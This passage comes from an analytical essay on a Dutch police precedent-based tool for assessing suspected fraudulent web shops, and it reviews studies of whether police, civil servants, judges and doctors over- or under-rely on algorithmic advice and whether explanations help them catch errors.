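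Adding a factor can stop a precedent from applying to a shop. Suppose the precedents require a shop to be judged trustworthy, but the analyst notices that its photographs come from another trader's site. The analyst adds "copied photographs" as a factor against the shop. No precedent has this factor, so the trustworthy precedents no longer apply, and the analyst can judge the shop fraudulent. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. The tool also stores the new factor so that an AI expert can later write an extractor and rules for it.

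This works only if the new factor counts as absent in the old cases, although nobody checked the old shops' photographs. Marking it as unknown would be more accurate, but under the rule that Odekerken and colleagues later introduced for incomplete precedents, a decision covers every way of filling in the unknown facts. The old trustworthy shops would then count as trustworthy even with copied photographs, and so would the new shop, despite the new factor. Designers who want to allow both new factors and incomplete precedents need to distinguish facts that an analyst considered irrelevant from facts that nobody had thought of yet.

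The rules are harder for analysts to change. Odekerken expects police experts would struggle to extend them without help, and suggests building a tool for this. Until that tool exists, an analyst who thinks a rule is wrong probably needs a specialist to fix it.

The analyst also decides when to stop investigating, and has to choose the outcome if the precedents do not settle the case.

### What the analyst may record

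The general method limits which decisions an analyst can store as precedents. The limits depend on possibility, that is, on which statuses the case could still have once all its facts are known. Odekerken's thesis sets them out in a table, given here in slightly shortened form:

| Statuses still possible | Stability status | Store as PRO | Store as CONTRA | Investigate further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
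| PRO | Stable-PRO | obsolete | forbidden | obsolete |
| CONTRA | Stable-CONTRA | forbidden | obsolete | obsolete |
| UNDECIDED | Stable-UNDECIDED | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| PRO, CONTRA | Unstable | forbidden | forbidden | required |
| PRO, UNDECIDED | Unstable | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| CONTRA, UNDECIDED | Unstable | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| PRO, CONTRA, UNDECIDED | Unstable | forbidden | forbidden | required |

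"Forbidden" means the entry would make the case base inconsistent. "Obsolete" means the action would not change the advice for this case or any later one.

The shop with six complaints, no trustmark and an untested payment option could still turn out to be CONTRA or UNDECIDED. The analyst can therefore store it as fraudulent immediately, but must test the payment option before storing it as trustworthy, so an analyst who is short of time can record only the accusation. When a shop could still be PRO or UNDECIDED, the bias favours the shop, because only the judgement that it is trustworthy is available without more work.

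These limits apply to the case base, not to what the police do about the shop. If further investigation is "required" but the analyst has no time for it, the definitions do not prevent the analyst from acting on a hunch and leaving the shop out of the case base.

In the model, investigating only means ruling out possible values, so it is correct to call further investigation "obsolete." But a second look at a shop can also reveal that a recorded fact is wrong or that the precedent was a mistake, and the table has no column for either discovery. An analyst who takes "obsolete" as an instruction would have no reason to look again.

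### Disagreeing with the precedents

Odekerken and colleagues assume that analysts follow the precedents whenever these force an outcome. Odekerken's thesis notes that, if all the facts are known, the decision in such a case "can be taken automatically". This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that an analyst check every piece of advice about a web shop. If the analyst is expected to agree with the advice, the check can only catch errors in the facts or the precedents.

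The method allows for disagreement. Odekerken and colleagues mention three possible causes: an earlier decision was a mistake, the meaning of a dimension's values has shifted over time, or the new case is an outlier. The analyst cannot simply store the conflicting decision, but has four other options.

For example, a shop has a trustmark, a terms page and four complaints. Shop A, which had a fake payment option and ten complaints, forces "trustworthy" on it whether or not its own payment option works. An analyst makes a test payment anyway, finds that the option is fake, and concludes that the shop is fraudulent. The analyst can now do one of the following:

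1. **Leave the new shop out of the case base.** The next shop like it will get the advice "trustworthy" again.
2. **Remove every precedent that forces "trustworthy" on it**, and then store the new shop if they wish. Here only shop A has to go. But A is the only trustworthy precedent in this small case base, so without it the precedents can't clear any shop.
3. **Correct the facts of those precedents.** If A's payment option did work after all, the corrected record no longer covers shops with a fake one.
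4. **Correct the facts of the new shop.** If its trustmark turns out to be false, A no longer applies and shop C forces "fraudulent".

The last two options are appropriate only if a recorded fact is wrong. If the facts are right and a colleague misjudged shop A, the analyst has to choose between the first two. Leaving the new shop out takes no effort, but the mistake stays in the case base. To fix it, the analyst has to remove A, which overturns a colleague's decision and means other shops lose their precedent. An analyst who agrees with the advice doesn't have to make this choice.

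The fourth option also lets an analyst get around the problem. An analyst who is sure that a shop is fraudulent could change a doubtful fact so that the precedent no longer applies, and the consistency check would accept the new record.

### Which mistakes spread

If an analyst wrongly accepts a forced outcome and stores it, the mistake harms that shop's customers or its owner. It does not change the advice on any later shop, because the new entry is redundant, like shop B in the earlier example.

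A mistake about an undecided shop does affect later advice, because it creates a precedent where there was none. How far it reaches depends on the shop's factors. Suppose the tool tracks ten factors, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If *k* of the ten are in the shop's favour, a decision that the shop is trustworthy settles

2¹⁰⁻ᵏ combinations,

because a later shop must match it on the *k* favourable factors and can have either value on the others. A decision that the shop is fraudulent settles 2ᵏ combinations.

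With eight factors in the shop's favour, "trustworthy" settles only 4 combinations and "fraudulent" settles 256. With two in its favour, the numbers are reversed. Other precedents may already cover some of these combinations, and some are much more common than others in practice. Still, decisions that go against most of the evidence settle the most combinations, and if the factors are at all reliable, these decisions are also the most likely to be wrong.

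The order of decisions also affects the advice. If two analysts would judge the same kind of undecided shop differently, whoever stores a decision first determines the advice for both, and the other has to go through the four options to change it. The resulting case base is consistent, but it might have been just as consistent if the opposite decision had been stored.

Some mistakes are also more likely to come to light than others. If the police wrongly clear a shop, its victims can still file a complaint, whatever the intake tool advises. But a shop wrongly taken offline cannot show that it is honest by delivering new orders, so correcting the mistake depends largely on the owner protesting.

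Stored copies of a forced outcome make it harder to correct the original mistake. Suppose shop A was wrongly stored as trustworthy, and analysts have since followed that precedent and stored two more shops as trustworthy. Both have a trustmark, a terms page and a fake payment option, but one has seven complaints and the other has three. An analyst now disputes the outcome for the shop with four complaints and removes every precedent that forces "trustworthy" on it. This removes shop A and the shop with seven complaints. The shop with three complaints stays, because it does not force that outcome on a shop with four.

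If the analyst then stores the disputed shop as fraudulent, the case base passes the consistency check. But among shops with a trustmark, a terms page and a fake payment option, those with three complaints now count as trustworthy and those with four as fraudulent. This boundary is left over from a mistake that somebody thought they had removed, and no analyst chose it.

The tool as Odekerken and Bex first described it would avoid this, because analysts add a shop to the case base only if the advice was "undecided". In the later table, storing a forced outcome is obsolete but not forbidden. If designers want to keep such entries, they could record which precedent forced each one. If shop A were removed, the tool would then alert the analyst to every decision that relied on it.

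### Consistency and inspection as a defence

The designers answer worries about control partly by appealing to consistency. If analysts judged each shop afresh, the outcome could depend on who was on duty. The a fortiori constraint prevents one kind of unfairness, where the police take one shop offline but clear another that is at least as bad on every recorded point. Contradictions in the Dutch driving-licence records suggest that experts working without such a system may be unfair in this way.

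The analyst can also trace errors by following the advice back to the precedent and the factors, and a factor back to the arguments and features behind it. Odekerken has published the algorithms as open-source code, so outsiders can check the method too, but not the judgements the police have stored.

This is a good reply to the objection that analysts could not find an error if they looked for one, but it does less to show that they will look. Inspection is also limited because the result model does not store reasons. An analyst who opens the record of shop A can see that somebody cleared a shop with a fake payment option, but not whether they had a good reason or made a mistake.

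### What is known about the tool in use

In 2020, Odekerken and Bex wrote that they were still building the web shop tool. *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police* (Borg and Bex, 2021) reported that the police were using several applications based on computational argumentation, with analysts and citizens as possible users. By 2023 the web shop tool existed and used what Odekerken and colleagues call a simplified version of their method. This version compares shops only on factors, so it may not enforce every limit in the table of permitted actions.

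Odekerken's thesis gives usage and agreement figures for the intake tool but not for the web shop tool, and it describes no test of the latter with analysts. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support*, published in print in March 2026, is about definitions, complexity and algorithms. It is therefore unknown how many shops the tool has assessed, how often analysts make the suggested checks, or how often they overrule a feature or depart from a precedent.

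Prompting analysts to make manual checks is thus a reasonable way to try to keep them alert, but nobody has shown that it works in this setting. A direct test would give analysts some shops with a planted error in a feature or a precedent, and count how many errors they catch. The police could also count the corrections that analysts make in normal use, but a low number could mean either that the extractors rarely make mistakes or that analysts rarely check them. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to investigate a sample of the same shops again without seeing the tool's advice.

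## Do officials defer to algorithmic advice?

The best evidence on whether people defer to automated advice comes from studies that did not involve the web shop tool. These studies looked at police staff who handle fraud reports, as well as police officers, civil servants, judges and doctors. In some, professionals ignored the advice, and in others they often followed it when it was wrong. The results differ partly because the studies measured deference in different ways.

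### Why agreement is a poor measure

The easiest thing to count is how often a person's decision agrees with the advice. Suppose a system advises on 100 web shops and is right about 90 of them. Three analysts each agree with it 90 times:

| Analyst | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
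| Anna | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| Bram | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90% |
| Chris | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 80% |

Anna catches every error. Bram is no more accurate than the system, so he would have done equally well by approving everything without looking. Chris accepts all ten errors and overrules ten correct recommendations, so he would have done better by approving everything.

To tell the three analysts apart, somebody has to find out which advice was wrong and calculate two rates. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the analyst follows, which is 0% for Anna, 50% for Bram and 100% for Chris. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that the analyst rejects, which is 0% for Anna, 6% for Bram and 11% for Chris.

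*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI system. The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those with wrong advice. The 0.2% measures how much harm the system did overall, which depends partly on how rarely it was wrong, so the 10% is the better measure of how well the pathologists guarded against its errors. If they had been equally careful with a system that was wrong 30% of the time, harm would have occurred in about 3% of all observations.

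To tell whether the advice caused the mistakes, researchers need the over-reliance rate and also decisions that people made without the system, either from a comparable group or from the same people at another time. Bram followed wrong advice on five shops, but he might have misjudged four of them without any advice.

*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses mainly in decision-making tasks. A team that always knew whose answer to trust would do at least as well as its better member, so people must be following some wrong advice, rejecting some right advice, or both.

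Algorithmic advice can improve an analyst's decisions even when the analyst and the system together do worse than the system alone. For example, the analyst might be right 75% of the time alone, the system 90% and the two together 85%. In that case, a police force that has ruled out full automation would still gain from using the system.

### The fraud staff who ignored the advice

The most direct evidence comes from the Dutch police. In *Screen-level bureaucrats in the age of algorithms*, Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2024) analysed 45 hours of observations and 12 in-depth interviews with staff who assess reports of online fraud. "Screen-level bureaucrats" are officials who deal with people's cases through a computer rather than face to face. The staff's department used a tool called Intelligent Crime Reporting to process incoming reports, according to *Algorithmization at the Dutch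 National Police*, an early outline of the study.

The software helped with administrative work by giving staff structured data, which left them more time for assessments that needed careful judgement. But when they had to decide about a report, they ignored the algorithm's advice and relied mostly on their own professional judgement.

If analysts and the intake tool reach the same conclusions separately, their 85% agreement may involve little or no deference.

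Observation has an advantage over experiments here because the staff were handling real reports in their normal surroundings. A researcher sitting beside them can notice that nobody uses the advice, which cannot be inferred from agreement figures, and can then interview them to find out why.

However, observations and interviews don't show which advice was right. Staff were sensible to ignore the advice if it was poor, but if it was good, they relied on it too little, and some victims or innocent sellers may have suffered as a result. Soares and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's advice has to be persuasive as well as accurate, but persuading staff is desirable only if the advice is better than what they would decide alone.

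The study also had no comparison group working without the tool. People may be more careful when a researcher is watching, and they may describe themselves in interviews as more independent than they are. Even staff who did ignore the advice worked from the facts the tool had collected.

### The officers who trusted advice they agreed with

Another Dutch study, *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), tested whether it matters if the advice fits what an officer already thinks. In the study, 124 police officers were given up to three short scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help close off the area and chose between two locations. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the suspects' escape routes and recommended a location.

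Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed officers to find out which location would seem right to them. For example, the officers said that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so a location near the motorway matched their professional judgement. In a 2 by 2 design, the system recommended either the location that matched this judgement or the other one, with or without a reason.

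The officers completed 294 scenarios and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Average trust was about 5.3 when the advice matched their judgement and 4.9 when it did not, a small but statistically significant difference. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, although the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 1% to 62%. Giving a reason had no significant effect on trust.

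Selten and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that officers don't trust AI blindly but follow recommendations that confirm what they already thought. On average, officers rated even advice that contradicted their judgment above the midpoint of the scale, so they did not distrust it. And an officer who goes to the motorway after the system recommends it may have been going there anyway. The experiment included a group that received no recommendation, which could have helped to settle this, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not fit any of their preregistered hypotheses. The scenarios also had no known right answer, so we can't tell whether officers trusted the system too much or too little.

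If fraud analysts respond in the same way, they will tend to trust precedent-based advice, because it comes from their own decisions and so will usually match their judgement. This is a weakness when the analysts share a mistaken belief. If all the analysts at a fraud centre overrate trustmarks, for example, their case base will contain that mistake, the system will repeat it, and an analyst who checks the advice against their own judgement will find nothing wrong. Selten and colleagues warn more generally that officers won't correct system errors that match their own bias.

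### Three experiments with a school board

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias and selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it agrees with one's existing beliefs. In their three Dutch experiments, participants acted as board members of a secondary school that could keep only two of its three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's performance. Some participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

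The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who dismissed that teacher was following the score despite the written evidence. In the second and third experiments, some participants saw a typical Dutch surname for the lowest-scoring teacher, and others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent.

The percentages below are the shares of participants who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

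| Experiment | Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The surname comparisons include only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

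None of the experiments found automation bias, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. Citizens treated the two alike, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often. This definition would miss people who defer too much to both, but around nine in ten participants overrode the score, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert.

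The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Citizens in the second experiment were more likely to follow a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan surname than for one with a Dutch surname, but the difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which tests only for an effect in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives p = 0.083. Most of the difference came from people who thought that consultants had produced the score. In that group, 12.9% followed the low score for a Moroccan surname and 6.2% for a Dutch one, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% among people who thought an algorithm had produced it. This contrast between the groups could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that algorithms reduce the problem, but it provides little direct evidence that people are selective about algorithmic advice in particular.

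The civil servants did the opposite and were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. They took part weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that counted nationality among its risk criteria, and wrongly accused many families, most with dual nationality, of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public algorithm.

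Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants warier of algorithms and more alert to discrimination. One result supports this: among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public organisations used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, not a significant difference. But the civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially because the invitation came from a panel with links to the government.

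There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to fraud analysts. First, the evidence against the score was on the same screen, so participants could reject the score without extra work. An analyst who doubts the advice on a web shop may have to spend half an hour on a test payment to find such evidence. Second, if the scores really were 95% accurate, they may have deserved more weight than a few lines from a personnel officer, so the participants who overrode them may not have made better decisions.

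### Judges, fines and bail

*Justitia ex machina* (Kolkman, Bex and colleagues, 2024) reports that using an AI system for appeals against traffic fines affected the decisions of legal experts at a Dutch court. The researchers helped to develop the system and studied it through interviews, observations, documents and an experiment with users. One of them, the senior judge Manuella van der Put, had designed and tested a system for such cases in her doctoral research. That system was not yet in use when Privacy-Web's *kunstmatige intelligentie kan rechters helpen bij verbeteren efficiency en kwaliteit* described it in 2022.

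The change in decisions is evidence of influence, but it shows over-reliance only if the decisions became worse. This is hard to tell for traffic appeals, because no later event shows whether the judge was right. Kolkman and colleagues think such systems are best used to support legal decisions, and that the way the court handles these appeals may reduce some of the risks.

Bail decisions are easier to check because it later becomes clear whether a released defendant returned to court or was arrested again. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the mostly American research on risk scores in criminal courts. That research includes the first randomised field trial with judges, which covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that combines nine facts about a defendant. Judges who received the score's recommendation followed it 70% of the time,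 but the trial detected no difference between them and the control group in how accurately they predicted who would reoffend.

Despite the 70% figure, the comparison with the control group suggests that the score had little effect on the court's decisions, although helpful and harmful changes could have cancelled each other out. A later analysis of the trial found that the score alone made more errors than the judges alone, so following it more closely would probably not have helped.

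Other studies in the review also found that judges often override risk scores, with mixed results. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, a minority outperformed the algorithm by overriding it. These judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges whose overrides made things worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave. Letting judges override the algorithm therefore improves decisions only when they have relevant information that it lacks.

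Officials can also override algorithmic advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, in which judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later found that departures from the algorithm's advice in sentencing tended to lengthen black defendants' sentences.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Most of the scores they cover are simple statistical formulas, so the conclusion may not extend to systems that produce fluent written arguments for their advice. Judges who don't over-rely on scores may still defer to other people. The review cites a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the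 prosecutor's recommendation.

### The doctors who followed wrong advice

The evidence of over-reliance is much stronger in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To establish the system's credibility, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

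| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have rated the same images without a suggestion, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include such a baseline. Correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely, and incorrect advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

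Trials with language models suggest that doctors can also underuse good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. GPT-4 did well on its own, which suggests that doctors left useful advice unused. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone. All three results are compatible with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so ignoring their advice would probably do more harm now.

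Doctors who do take a model's advice can be misled by it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects named in its title. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate. Doctors therefore both follow wrong advice and ignore correct advice. The study of the fraud staff could not count either error, so these findings do not justify describing doctors as deferential and police staff as independent.

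### What could explain the differences

Expertise is part of the explanation. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Police staff who assess fraud reports every day, and judges who set bail every day, may also need advice less and be more confident in rejecting it.

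Ordinary citizens on an imaginary school board overrode the score nine times out of ten, while experienced radiologists often deferred to the system. Expertise can't explain this difference, and a likelier reason is how easily each group could find grounds for disagreeing. The citizens had a written evaluation that contradicted the score, whereas the radiologists had to find the contradiction in the mammogram, and an ambiguous image can seem to confirm any advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. If so, a fraud analyst may readily reject advice when a visible fact, such as a forged trustmark logo, contradicts it, but still accept advice that only a test payment could disprove.

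How much deference is appropriate depends on how good the advice is. Suppose an analyst working alone judges 80% of shops correctly, the system has to call every shop either trustworthy or fraudulent, and the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the system's accuracy is *s*, the chance that it is the system is

0.2*s* / (0.2*s* + 0.8(1 − *s*)).

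When an analyst and a system disagree, a system that is right 95% of the time overall will be right in about 83% of those cases, so an analyst who always trusts their own judgement will usually be wrong. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the figure is about 37%, and the analyst should usually overrule it.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst can't tell which cases the system tends to get wrong. An analyst who knows that it often misreads trustmark logos can do better by overruling it on shops that display them and following it on the rest. The more successful judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have done something similar.

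A heavy workload probably increases deference. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced automation bias to how people divide their attention. They found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. This is a concern for a fraud centre that has struggled to keep up with its reports. But time pressure can also make people ignore a system if reading its advice takes longer than deciding without it. The doctors who used GPT-4 in the 2025 trial took longer, and busy staff with their own routine might not spend the extra time. The effect of workload depends largely on whether approving the advice is the quickest way to finish a case.

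Accountability can also make people rely on advice either more or less. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when a personnel evaluator could see how much they relied on them. They may have worried about seeming unable to do the job themselves. An official could instead worry that overruling the system will be hard to defend if the decision turns out badly. Neither worry depends on whether the advice is right, so telling officials that somebody is watching may change how often they follow advice without making them better at spotting errors.

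When the advice appears may also matter. A person who has already formed a view can compare it with the advice, while someone who sees the advice first may look mainly for facts that fit it. The 2026 trial in *AI Consilium* tested both orders, and doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources whether it gave the first opinion or the second. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient, and found a sign of over-reliance. Those doctors were in a similar position to an analyst who receives provisional advice about a shop before anyone has checked all the facts.

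People may change how they treat a system as they gain experience with it, but most participants in these experiments used theirs only briefly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials to defer more once they have seen algorithms perform well, and the radiologists did follow many wrong suggestions after a run of ten correct ones. Stevenson and Doleac found the opposite among judges, whom the algorithm's advice influenced less over time. One possible reason is that judges get little feedback. They may wait months to learn whether a defendant reoffended, and they never learn what a jailed defendant would have done, so they have little chance to come to trust even a good score. Fraud analysts may learn of their mistakes sooner, because new complaints keep arriving about a shop they wrongly cleared. The 45 hours of observation at the Dutch police cannot show whether staff who ignored the advice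 would still ignore it after seeing it proved right many times.

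## Do precedents and arguments given as reasons make people more critical?

Both police tools give reasons for their advice. The web shop tool's sample advice cites an earlier shop as the precedent, and the intake tool gives citizens the reason their complaint does not count as fraud. Reasons could help people find mistakes. If the web shop tool advises that a shop is trustworthy because of shop A, an analyst who reads that shop A had a fake payment option and ten complaints may wonder why anyone cleared it. But the analyst could also conclude that a colleague has already settled the matter, and approve the advice sooner than without a reason.

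The error-spotting hypothesis is that reasons help people tell right advice from wrong, so they follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong. The persuasion hypothesis is that reasons make all advice more convincing, so people follow more of it, whether it is right or wrong.

### Why better decisions do not prove better scrutiny

An experiment that reports only how many decisions were correct cannot separate the two hypotheses. Suppose there are two possible answers and the system is right in a share *s* of cases. If people follow a share *r* of the right advice and a share *w* of the wrong advice, their accuracy is

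*s* · *r* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *w*).

Now suppose that an explanation raises both *r* and *w* by ten percentage points. People are no better at spotting errors, but if the system is right 90% of the time, their accuracy still rises by eight points, because most of the extra advice they follow is right. If the system is right 40% of the time, their accuracy falls by two points. The error-spotting hypothesis predicts that the gap between *r* and *w* will widen because *w* falls, so researchers testing it have to report the two rates separately.

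*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations written in ordinary language. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Decisions improved slightly overall, but there was no sign that participants got better at catching errors.

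In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then chose again. When the suggestion contradicted their first choice, they kept their answer about half the time if the suggestion was right, and switched about a third of the time if it was wrong. The most misleading format seems to depend on people's experience with AI. Participants without previous experience found text explanations the most convincing, whether the suggestion was right or wrong, and wrong suggestions explained in text misled them in 73.3% of cases. Bar charts misled those with experience most often, in 59.0% of cases.

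### Past examples as explanations

The experiments closest to precedent-based advice explain a system's advice by showing similar past cases. They disagree about whether this helps.

In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked people without diabetes to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and needed to choose an insulin dose. A fictitious system advised them to take either more or less insulin than usual. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule stating when the advice would have changed. A third saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved right and one in which the opposite advice had.

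The system made mistakes because some of its thresholds were slightly wrong. For example, the correct dose was higher on days above 26°C, but the system only took heat into account above 31°C. The 45 participants first practised on 18 situations and learned after each whether they had chosen correctly, so they could discover that the advice was wrong a third of the time. They then made decisions in 30 more situations.

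Explaining advice with examples or with rules made people follow it more often, but neither led to significantly more correct decisions. Right advice was twice as common as wrong advice, so if accuracy really did not change, the share of wrong advice that people followed must have risen by twice as many percentage points as the share of right advice they followed. That would be worse than persuasion that affects all advice equally. However, each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and the group that saw examples did make the most correct decisions. The increase in following advice is also fragile for rules, because it was barely significant (p = 0.049) and the analysis left out one participant who had followed the advice only a third of the time. The increase was much clearer for examples (p < 0.001).

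A separate experiment with 45 other people tested whether the explanations helped them understand the system. Rules helped people name the factor that decided the advice, but neither rules nor examples helped them predict what the system would advise in new situations. People who saw rules felt they understood the system better, but how well people thought they understood it did not correlate with how well they did on the tests. Asking analysts whether an explanation is clear is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps them catch errors.

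Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result. They asked 26 people either to judge from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 or to guess someone's profession from an online biography. Each participant first decided 16 cases alone. They then decided the same cases with an AI's prediction, thinking aloud as they worked. The AI was right on ten of the 16.

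For half the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature, such as age or a particular word, had contributed to the prediction. These explanations did not improve participants' decisions compared with working alone, and they increased over-reliance. For the other half, participants saw the two most similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. These examples reduced over-reliance, and participants did better with them than they or the AI did alone. They could not have achieved this by copying the true answers from the similar cases, which would have been right only about 60% of the time.

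Participants' comments suggest why. One complained that the coloured highlights on the biographies made them "think less", and another said they scanned the coloured words instead of reading more of the text. The examples appeared next to the case, so participants could form their own opinion first. The examples also showed when the AI had been wrong about a similar person, which warned participants that it might be wrong again.

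The study was small, and its participants were far from typical. Nearly three-quarters often used machine learning or considered themselves experts in it. They had already judged every case alone, and having to think aloud may have made them pay more attention than they would at work.

The results may differ partly because the teams chose their examples differently. Van der Waa's team always showed a past case in which the advice had been right, and the contrasting case described a different situation, so neither gave people a reason to doubt the advice. Chen's team showed the two nearest cases whatever their outcome, and these sometimes contradicted the AI. If this explains the difference, examples make people more critical only when the examples can contradict the advice.

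Under the a fortiori constraint, only a past case decided as "trustworthy" can force the outcome "trustworthy", so the cited precedent always agrees with the advice. In a consistent case base, no other precedent forces the opposite outcome. An analyst who asks for the reasons will therefore see a past decision that supports the advice, even if the advice is wrong.

Other research is also divided. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people relied on AI more appropriately when explanations contained examples than when they contained only features. But it also warns that correct examples can mislead people when the AI's recommendation is wrong, and cites a study by Morrison and colleagues in which experts were more prone to this than other people. Wang and Yin found instead that features, but not examples, helped people accept correct predictions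 and reject wrong ones.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that the effect of an explanation depends largely on whether it contains useful information that the person lacks. It reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people had to detect deceptive texts. The explanations, which included examples, contained a good deal of such information, and decisions improved. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, which they could already do well from the text itself. The explanations added little, and decisions barely improved.

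A precedent gives a fraud analyst new information if the analyst doesn't know how colleagues judged similar shops. But it adds no information about whether the new shop's payment option works, which may be what the decision should depend on.

### Case Law Grounding

In the experiments so far, the examples explained a prediction. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, left out the prediction and had people decide for themselves from past cases, to find out whether precedents lead to more consistent decisions than written rules.

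Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities judged whether to keep or remove comments posted there. Another 60 people, from two groups with different experiences of online abuse, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Some participants worked from the community's rules or a set of rating guidelines. The others saw 15 similar past cases with their outcomes and marked each one as a precedent or as not applicable.

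The researchers then derived a decision from the precedents that the participant had selected. They called these precedents *binding* because the participant could choose which ones applied but could not depart from their outcomes. They also asked the same participants what they would decide if they could ignore the precedents. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each method was than using rules, where "accurate" means matching the group's own earlier judgements.

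| Group | People, binding precedents | People, free to decide | Language model, binding precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | +16.7 | no significant difference | +23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | no significant difference | +20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | +23.3 | no significant difference | +23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | +16.0 | no significant difference | +32.9 |
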